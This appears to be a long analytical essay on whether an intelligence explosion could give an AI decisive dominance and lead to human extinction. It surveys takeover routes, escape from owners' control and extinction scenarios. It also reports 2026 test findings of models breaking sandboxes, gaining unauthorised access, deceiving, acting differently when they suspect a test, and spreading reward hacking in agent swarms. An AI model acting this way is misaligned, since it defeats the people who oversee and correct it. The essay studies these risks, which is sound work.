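METR estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic in autumn 2026. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) suggests a theoretical maximum of roughly a hundred times. At that speed, AI's effective computing power, which counts better software as extra computing power, would double about every day instead of every three months.

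A lead can matter even if progress never speeds up. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. A rival one year behind would still be at 66 when the leader reached 200.

But the gap doesn't last by itself. When the rival automates its own research, it also speeds up tenfold, and then stays five years' worth of progress behind. If the leader's explosion levels off after ten years' worth of progress, the rival catches up six months later. The leader therefore has about six months when it is far stronger than anyone else. To become dominant, it must use that time to make its position permanent, perhaps by disabling the rival's computers.

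Yudkowsky described a seven-day lead growing into a technological gap large enough for the leading AI to shut down its competitors. Fitting five years of progress into seven days would require a speedup of about 260 times, well beyond the maximum that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider. They also think a jump to superintelligence within days is very unlikely, partly because training takes too long. A lead of several months is a more plausible route to dominance.

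### Theft, chips and electricity

A rival could close a five-year gap in an afternoon by stealing the leader's model, but as the Modern War Institute at West Point points out, it would still need chips to run the model. The Institute counts more than 4,000 data centres in the United States and about 400 in China, though it considers the American advantage less decisive than it looks. The count is a crude measure because data centres differ enormously in size. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so it would probably fall behind again and have to keep stealing.

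The leader depends on chips and electricity too. Its AI runs in large buildings that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. A government could cut off the power, and a foreign enemy could bomb the site. An AI that wanted to take control would have to get past this vulnerable stage before people understood what it was doing, or persuade them that they needed it too much to switch it off.

Economic feedback could make a lead last even without self-improvement. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates competition in advanced AI between two blocs. Customers' use of an AI produces data that improve it, and the profits pay for infrastructure that the other side can't match. In some simulations, technology spreads and the follower catches up, but in others the feedback passes a critical threshold and a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance. The follower gains much more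 by acting while the gap is small than by acting later.

The companion post *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that the model covers income but leaves out military power, alliances and third parties. The dominance the argument needs is harder to achieve than an economic lead. A country can be many times richer than a nuclear-armed neighbour and still be unable to impose its will on it.

Whether an AI could dominate also depends on how strong its opponents are. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology powerful enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be powerful enough today. Likewise, a superintelligence might easily overpower people who had only the tools of 2026, but its opponents would have AI systems perhaps six months older than it.

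### One project or the whole economy

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about who would pull ahead in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*). He meant that the increase would take weeks or hours and that a single project would outpace everybody else. Hanson expected the gains to spread across the economy.

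Hanson asked readers to consider investing in an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools in secret, use them to make better tools, and emerge when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in much this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

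Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because what his team built didn't improve the team's own abilities quickly enough. A computer mouse makes an engineer a little more productive but no cleverer, whereas an AI could improve the program it thinks with.

They also disagreed about which history was relevant. Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, counts only three sudden, lasting increases in the world's capacity for growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains spread more equally than the time before, and he thinks better ways of sharing innovations were the main cause of all three. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that anyone predicting the effects of a 100-megaton bomb would start with what the bomb does, not with economic trends. Three events are also a very small sample.

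But Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree that whether a leader pulls away or loses its advantage depends on whether its improvements spread to others. Yudkowsky says that early humans left chimpanzees further and further behind because human genetic improvements could not pass to chimpanzees. China, by contrast, was growing at about 8 per cent a year when Australia was growing at 3, because China could cheaply import knowledge others had already produced.

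On that test, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and they depend on many of the same chip suppliers, which supports Hanson's view. But they keep much of their research secret. Automation might also reduce leaks, because an artificial researcher can't resign and take what it knows to a competitor.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's smaller predictions and finds that Hanson probably did a little better. According to *Foom and Doom 1*, whose author is closer to Yudkowsky's views, most AI safety researchers now regard the sudden rise of a single small project as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". That counts against an unnoticed machine in a basement becoming dominant, but much less against a company that owns a large share of the world's AI chips, which could outpace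 everyone else without starting small or going unnoticed.

### From software to factories

A software explosion on its own produces more and better thinking. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two further feedback loops that could turn this into physical capacity. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, existing factories make them, and the extra computing power supports more AI to design the next chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine materials and build and run the factories, and the additional chips help AI design better robots.

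| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate on its own | Room for improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the probabilities leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The slower loops seem more likely to accelerate because they face less severe diminishing returns. If robots can do all the work of making robots, twice as many robots can make twice as many more, and any improvement in their design then makes the loop accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90 per cent with all three loops running.

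This matters for dominance because the loop with the longest delays yields the most physical power. Robots that can build a chip factory can presumably also build power stations and weapons. So an AI might be superintelligent for years and still rely on people to make things for it. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before slowing down, and the industrial loops take over later, starting slowly. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the other loops before the software explosion fades.

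The slower loops also involve more companies and countries, each of which could bargain, copy the technology or refuse to cooperate. Whoever owned the existing chips and algorithms would control a software explosion, and that might be a single American company. Better chips would require cooperation from companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that needed mines, building sites and power stations would involve many more countries, and might favour China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly.

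Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay that is part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thinks robotics would cause a delay of a few years at most, because its remaining problems are mainly in software. He expects regulation and public resistance to slow the spread of robot factories, but thinks military competition might force governments to remove the barriers.

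Aschenbrenner also thinks that superintelligence could take power without robots, by hacking armies and elections, persuading generals, or paying someone to make a biological weapon. He compares this to Hernán Cortés's conquest of an Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards. But Cortés also had many thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. The conquest shows that a small group can defeat a large empire without bringing an industrial economy along, though it may need a lot of local help.

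### The comparison with chimpanzees

People often predict that superintelligent AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky notes that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet differ enormously in what they can do. Perhaps a few last changes turned a fairly good mind into a vastly more powerful one, and AI might make a similar jump. Greater numbers don't make up for such a difference, since four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can.

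Yudkowsky says that this only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because the two lines separated long enough ago for many small changes to add up, and because the comparison may not apply to machines that people design. Magnus Vinding (2020) makes a more basic objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He argues that the difference in understanding and technology between humans and chimpanzees is a step from zero to one, which can't happen again. For example, humans already have symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack, so a cleverer species could use language better than we do but couldn't gain the same advantage over us by acquiring it.

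This is a good reason not to expect the same jump again. But AI might gain a different ability that humans lack entirely, since companies can copy a trained AI with everything it knows. Nobody knows whether that is as big an advantage as language was. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a modest biological change once led to overwhelming power, but it is little evidence of how likely that is to happen again.

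### Power from society

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks it is mostly wrong to explain human dominance over other animals by human intelligence, as many people do. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people gathered and shared, and from systems such as banking that let millions of them work together.

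We should not expect an AI that is somewhat cleverer than a person to match a society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians of the century. Intelligence also brings only a modest advantage within modern society. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and observes that Mensa is not a major force in the world.

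An AI would also lack much of what gives people influence, such as property and the right to vote, and people have good reason not to trust it. Its human opponents would have AI tools of their own.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding makes an argument about growth that resembles Jebari and Lundborg's distinction between intelligence and techne. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Vinding also cites the engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which used its own chips to design better ones but grew more slowly as it got larger.

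These objections are strong against the idea that one slightly superhuman AI would quickly take over, but weaker against an explosion, which would produce something closer to a society of AIs. GovAI's estimate of 20 million artificial researchers is about 200 times the Manhattan Project's workforce. Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and admits that, if so, her point may make little difference to the outcome.

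Yudkowsky adds that humanity thinks much less efficiently than you might expect from its population. Most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend decades in education, work on their problems for only part of each day, and have to share ideas through speech and writing. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete with all of human science. This is only a guess about thinking, and it doesn't cover factories or armies.

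Intel's slowdown is also limited evidence because people were still doing much of the design work. An AI seeking power over people needs control of the cars and engines that already exist, not faster or more efficient ones. People might hand over some of that control for their own reasons, as the gradual disempowerment view predicts.

Grace's comparison with corporations is harder to answer. Corporations can do things no individual can, and they pursue aims that differ from most people's, but they haven't taken over the world. One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak secrets and resign. Grace anticipates this reply and says that people who make the argument about AI must then state this difference explicitly. They should, because an AI becomes much more dangerous when it can do without human cooperation, which may happen long after it surpasses human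 intelligence.

### One AI, many AIs or a few people

Much of the evidence about leads concerns companies and countries. If the leader's AI does what it is told, an explosion gives power to the people who command that AI. Davidson and colleagues warn that they might use this power to stage a coup. Everyone else could be permanently disempowered, which could be terrible, but humans would still be in charge, so this outcome need not lead directly to a world without people.

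To become dominant, a single AI must also escape the control of its owners, who have the best chance of noticing disobedience and can switch off its computers. A six-month lead over other companies doesn't help with this. The AI's advantage over its owners depends on how much it can hide from them and how much of the work they have stopped doing themselves. An explosion would increase both, since it would leave people little time to check research they no longer did.

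Many AIs could also be dominant together. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo discussed a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems effectively control everything, including robot armies and the information people see. Such systems might cooperate, especially if they were copies of the same model. If they competed, people might be able to play them off against each other for a while.

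The shared gains that Hanson describes might not reach people. AIs could share improvements with one another, but Yudkowsky points out that human brains have "no USB ports" through which to receive them. He compares people in such a world to countries that shut out foreign investment and stay poor while others grow. AIs that could inspect each other's code might also make agreements they could trust and exclude people, whose promises are harder to verify.

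Still, people would probably have better prospects among many AIs than under a single dominant one, where everything would depend on what that AI wanted. Yudkowsky notes that if one of a million cooperating AIs cared about humans, it could use its share of the universe for things people value, and even a millionth of the universe would be an enormous amount.

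## Whether a dominant AI would share human aims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence does not guarantee that an AI will care about people. An AI clever enough to dominate the world might also be clever enough to understand why people matter. If this understanding always led an AI to care about them, the fourth step of the argument, misaligned aims, would fail.

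### Two theses about aims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Some philosophers think there are moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom answers that an AI could plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

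Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss another objection, from the philosophers Müller and Cannon. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals and change them, and that an AI that could do this would look for ethically coherent goals. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

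The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could physically exist, which is a stronger claim than that they are logically possible. But we can't infer from either claim how often training would produce such an agent.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. An AI that wanted to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants and rent computers. It would have a reason to stay running, because it couldn't prove anything if someone switched it off. It would also have a reason to keep this goal, because an AI that lost it would stop proving theorems. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals could matter more to an AI than surviving. Software can copy itself, so it may lose little when one copy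 stops, but retraining every copy would end the pursuit of the goal.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many agents would have a reason to gather resources and resist interference. Other considerations can outweigh that reason. For example, an AI might expect people to catch and punish it, or one of its final goals might be to let people correct it. An AI with a good goal, such as curing cancer, would also have a reason to gather resources, because more money and computers would help it.

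The two theses show that intelligence doesn't guarantee safe aims and that a wide range of aims could be dangerous in a sufficiently powerful AI, but not that bad aims are likely. Bales and colleagues point out that safety depends on the goals that future systems actually develop, and that developers' intentions, training data and training methods will all constrain those goals. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now that companies start by training a model on an enormous amount of human writing. However, a model can learn what people value without adopting those values.

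### How training can produce the wrong aims

The argument that bad aims are likely depends on how AIs are trained. Developers usually reward an AI for results, and the reward can differ from what they want. Bales and colleagues describe an AI trained to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, but it learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely.

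An AI can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, as Yudkowsky and Soares argued with their example of squirrels. Researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which protected it. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

These examples show that the problem is real, but both AIs merely wasted their time. The fourth step needs a far more serious error.

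### Whether AI will pursue goals strongly enough

Grace doubts that AI will pursue goals in the sense the argument depends on. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but it doesn't set up a mining empire to pay for better heating. An ideal maximiser would, if that made the right temperature even slightly more likely. Many useful systems could fall between the two. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". Such a robot might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied.

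She also argues that customers may not want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If strong goal pursuit causes unpleasant surprises, companies have a commercial reason to avoid it.

One reply is that a consistent agent has an advantage over an inconsistent one. Suppose an AI prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. A capable AI would want to avoid this, so it might change itself until it behaved like a maximiser. Grace answers that an AI could fix one inconsistency and create another, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure to become consistent is. The philosophers Bales and Thornley have also disputed that an agent must be a maximiser to avoid exploitation.

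A better reply, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that AI with goals is more useful, so companies will end up building it. Events since 2022 support this. Grace thought demand might be mostly for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and stop. By 2026, companies were selling agents that worked on long projects, and Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. But an agent can work hard on a project and still stop when it is finished, so these products show that AI is becoming less like a thermostat, not that it will end up as a maximiser.

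Grace similarly argues that an AI would need long-term goals to have a reason to take over the world. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time raising money for chess lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for AI that does. But an intelligence explosion would weaken this objection. If an AI could gain control within a year, a goal that extended only two years ahead might give it a reason to try.

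### How close is close enough

Grace's other main objection is that slightly wrong aims may be harmless. People disagree about values, yet few would call it a catastrophe if someone with somewhat different values had more influence over the future. So a range of aims is acceptable, and training only has to produce aims within that range.

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If an AI had all our values except our dislike of boredom, for example, it might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace replies that a person might make this kind of mistake when writing a list of values from memory, but AI learns from examples and makes different mistakes. A face without a nose looks terrible, but AI trained on photographs almost never leaves it out.

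The comparison with faces is a good answer to the fear that AI will forget something obvious, but a picture generator produces a typical face, while a powerful AI with a goal would search for whatever outcome scored highest by its own standards. Such a search tends to find the cases where those standards are wrong. In the boat race, points and winning probably went together in most ordinary play, but the AI found a way to score points without winning.

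Grace herself names a more serious exception. Training might produce an AI that understood its situation and pretended to have the intended aims so that people would release it. Its real aims could be almost anything, and more examples of good behaviour would only teach it to pretend better.

Without such deception, Grace's objection seems especially strong against the fourth step. An AI that valued joy a little too much relative to satisfaction might build a future that many people disliked, but it would be unlikely to stop valuing human survival. Most of the case for the fourth step therefore depends on errors in an AI's values that are large, hidden, or only matter once the AI is very powerful.

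### What the tests of 2026 found

Tests of current models can show whether training produces errors like these. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. In one test, the model ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, whose barriers the testers had deliberately weakened. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The figure was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, which came out in June.

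That is a large improvement in five months. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it thought it was being watched. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that in 96 per cent of cases in an alignment test, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was being tested.

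A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

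Lermen (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that Mythos Preview, an older model, showed internal signs of test awareness in 29 per cent of transcripts but mentioned it in only about 1 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved modestly more often, for instance by cooperating with harmful instructions, so the tests had made it look somewhat better than it was. This doesn't show that the effect is equally small in Mythos 5.2. Noticing a test isn't in itself a sign of bad aims, since a perceptive person would also notice that a situation was artificial.

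Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a security test, Mythos 5 took actions that the testers had not permitted and that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, so these cases are weaker evidence that the models disregarded real people. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Anthropic nonetheless raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain.

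OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is evidence that newer models are not automatically better aligned, that tests can catch a problem, and that a company will sometimes give up a release because of one. In an intelligence explosion, though, the most dangerous use of a model might be inside the company, which cancelling a release need not prevent.

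Some faults may also appear only when models work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop others from cheating, and agents carried the habit over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A company that tested these agents one at a time would have greatly overestimated their honesty in a group, and an automated laboratory would use very large groups of agents.

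### From current models to superintelligence

The 2026 tests support the claim that training often produces behaviour that developers don't want. Companies with strong reasons to fix this problem have tried for years without solving it, so it would be surprising if it disappeared by itself in more capable systems.

But none of these results shows an AI with a lasting aim that leaves out human survival. An agent that cheats on a task acts as though it wants credit for the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a model that was sometimes reckless in pursuit of a user's goals, with internal signs that it knew it was overstepping. That is a bad trait, but it is closer to an employee's overzealousness than to indifference about whether anyone lives.

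Good results from today's models are equally hard to extend to more powerful ones. Today's models could not take over the world if they tried, so their behaviour can't show what they would do if they could. This is the core of the single-attempt argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judges it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, undetected misalignment that is present in all situations. It lists as one of its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

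Outside checks on this judgement are limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the newer model, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. This is reassuring about the models of 2026, but a superintelligence could differ from them more than they differ from GPT-2.

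### What an explosion would change

Anthropic took five months to go from Mythos 5, which had a 39 per cent rate of sandbox-breaking, to Mythos 5.2. If AI progressed ten times as fast, the same advance in capability would take about two weeks. AI could also speed up some of the safety work, but people would still need time to read the results, argue about them and decide what to do.

People could read very little of what the AI produced. Lermen considers 10,000 AI researchers that each generate 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion a day together. A thousand people reading full-time could get through about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Other AI systems would have to summarise the rest, and people would have to trust the summaries. Monitoring systems can now also read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but Lermen worries that AI researchers might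 replace written reasoning with a more efficient form that people can't read.

People might also stop disagreeing with the AI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks whether a judge will ever go against a computer that has labelled a defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple program about a familiar kind of decision, AI developers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe. Even an AI that sincerely wanted people's opinion might not get a useful one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

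Faults could pass from one generation of AI to the next without any AI intending it. If an AI writes the training tasks for its successor and marks the answers, it will reward any cheating that it misses or considers acceptable. The successor learns to cheat, and may be even more lenient when it marks the next model's answers. OpenAI's Sol has already post-trained a smaller model, so part of this process exists.

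An AI with aims of its own might also pass them on deliberately. By Bostrom's reasoning, it would want future systems to share its final goals, and designing its successor would be its best opportunity to ensure that they did. But the same reasoning could make it reluctant to build a successor at all. Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI unable to control the goals of an improved version may see self-improvement as a risk to avoid. A misaligned AI would then face its own alignment problem, and might delay the intelligence explosion until it had solved it. That caution is somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't stop an AI from unintentionally passing on faults like lenient marking.

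The risk of a serious fault also grows with the number of generations. Suppose each generation has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that all later generations inherit. After 20 generations, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If checks catch and remove nine faults in ten, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, and a later generation might repair an inherited fault. But the example shows why the quality of checks matters more when many generations follow each other quickly, which is also when people have the least time for checking.

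Lermen adds that companies can currently respond to a bad model by retraining it, going back to an older one or pausing. A strongly superhuman AI might be able to prevent all of these.

### AI that does alignment research

An intelligence explosion would also supply millions of artificial researchers who could work on alignment. If they sped up alignment research as much as everything else, safety methods could still keep up with AI's abilities, even though people would have less calendar time.

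There is some evidence that AI can do this work. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, Claude reduced ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Companies find these kinds of fault in their own models. Claude's best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

But the researchers already knew about all ten faults and could measure them. Lermen argues that automation will favour capabilities research because its results are easier to score. Nobody has a reliable score for whether an AI would seek power if it had the chance. An AI that recognises tests can also score well on alignment without being aligned, but it can't fake the ability to solve a hard mathematical problem. Some alignment questions are conceptual, such as what an AI should do when two people it works for give it conflicting instructions. AI's weak research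 judgement would be a particular handicap on these questions.

Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people hand over all of the work, building the AI that does it is the last alignment research they do themselves, and they have to get it right without the AI's help. He thinks automated research is better than nothing if an intelligence explosion is going to happen anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

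This objection is strong against handing over everything but weaker against using AI as an assistant. People can test an AI's method for making another model less deceptive without fully trusting the AI, by applying the method to models in which they have planted a known fault. An AI trying to sabotage the research would have to propose methods that passed such tests and failed later, which is harder than simply doing bad work. AI companies can also decide how much of this research gets done, because the chips that run a million AI capability researchers could run alignment researchers instead.

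## Whether losing control would mean extinction

If alignment research fails and an AI with the wrong aims becomes dominant, humanity has lost control of its future, but everyone may still be alive. The last step of the argument is that the AI's pursuit of its aims then leaves no humans, and people often assume this without arguing for it. The word "doom" obscures the difference between losing control and extinction. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some experts who estimate the probability of doom mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

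A dominant AI might kill people because they could resist it. Its industry might also make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, or people might lose the land and supplies they need to survive and die out over generations. An argument that one of these would happen does little to show whether the others would.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how a failure involving AI could spread and which barriers would have to give way before it caused a permanent loss. They distinguish between extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. A disaster could wreck the world economy without destroying civilisation, and civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, since people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain both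 why nobody would stop the disaster and why no group would survive it.

They split the total risk into two parts. In simpler notation than theirs:

probability of a permanent loss = p × (1 − Q) + s

Here p is the probability that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent losses if that happens, and s is the probability of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe, for instance through gradual disempowerment. With invented values of 10 per cent for p, 80 per cent for Q and 3 per cent for s, the first term is 2 per cent (10 per cent × 20 per cent), and the total probability of a permanent loss is 5 per cent.

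Suppose that better safeguards prevent half of the catastrophes that humanity would have recovered from. p falls to 6 per cent, but Q also falls, to 67 per cent, because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average. The first part of the risk is still 2 per cent, so preventing many AI disasters need not make extinction any less likely. The formula is true by definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of its terms. They suggest that researchers instead measure smaller things, such as how often people detect dangerous behaviour while they can still stop it.

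### Killing everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, describes a 2025 study he led on whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. His team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team then tried to disprove this by considering scenarios involving nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

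The team did not expect nuclear war to cause human extinction. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but these could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all of the world's farmland. They would also raise less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team expected that some people would survive and might rebuild.

A pandemic was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought engineered diseases might kill an even larger share. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

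A deliberate release of much more potent greenhouse gases might leave people nowhere to live, whereas ordinary global warming would leave at least the areas near the poles habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team as calling this "a true extinction threat" but also acknowledging that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

The team concluded that to succeed in any of these scenarios, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, hide its actions while persuading people to help, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to, but that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

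The last requirement is a serious obstacle for any AI that depends on today's economy. Yudkowsky has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, objects that an AI that did this to a society like today's would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations. To survive, the AI would first need robots that could replace people throughout the supply chain, and the industrial feedback loops that would produce them may lag years behind the software.

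RAND's study is good evidence that an AI in today's position could not easily wipe out humanity. It is much weaker evidence about the fifth step, because that step starts after the AI has become dominant. By then the AI controls the physical systems it needs, has little reason to hide, and has probably found a way to do without human workers. Of RAND's four requirements, only the aim of wiping out humanity is still in doubt. The AI could also combine several methods and take as long as it liked. RAND also notes that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, which a dominant AI could cause.

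Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases. These measures would make a takeover harder but would do little after one, when the AI would be running the monitoring.

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a dominant AI might want people dead because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching all of them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman disputes this in the comments, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive, so an AI with enough resources to feed people could also watch them.

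Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks weaker AIs are more likely to kill on a large scale, because they can't be confident of winning otherwise. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, though an AI that still needed human allies might gain by keeping deaths low. An AI therefore has the strongest reason to kill people while it is relatively weak, which is also when it would find killing everyone hardest. This makes enormous numbers of deaths during a takeover more plausible than extinction.

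### Industry as the cause of death

An AI could also cause extinction without aiming to. RAND's finding that extinction has to be deliberate applies only to the three methods it examined, which did not include industrial growth beyond what the planet can sustain.

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI started with as much power as humanity uses now, got it from a source such as nuclear fusion, and doubled the supply every year, then after 13 years its machines would give off more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would become too hot for people well before that. If the AI relied on sunlight instead, it would produce less extra heat but would need to cover much of the land with solar panels.

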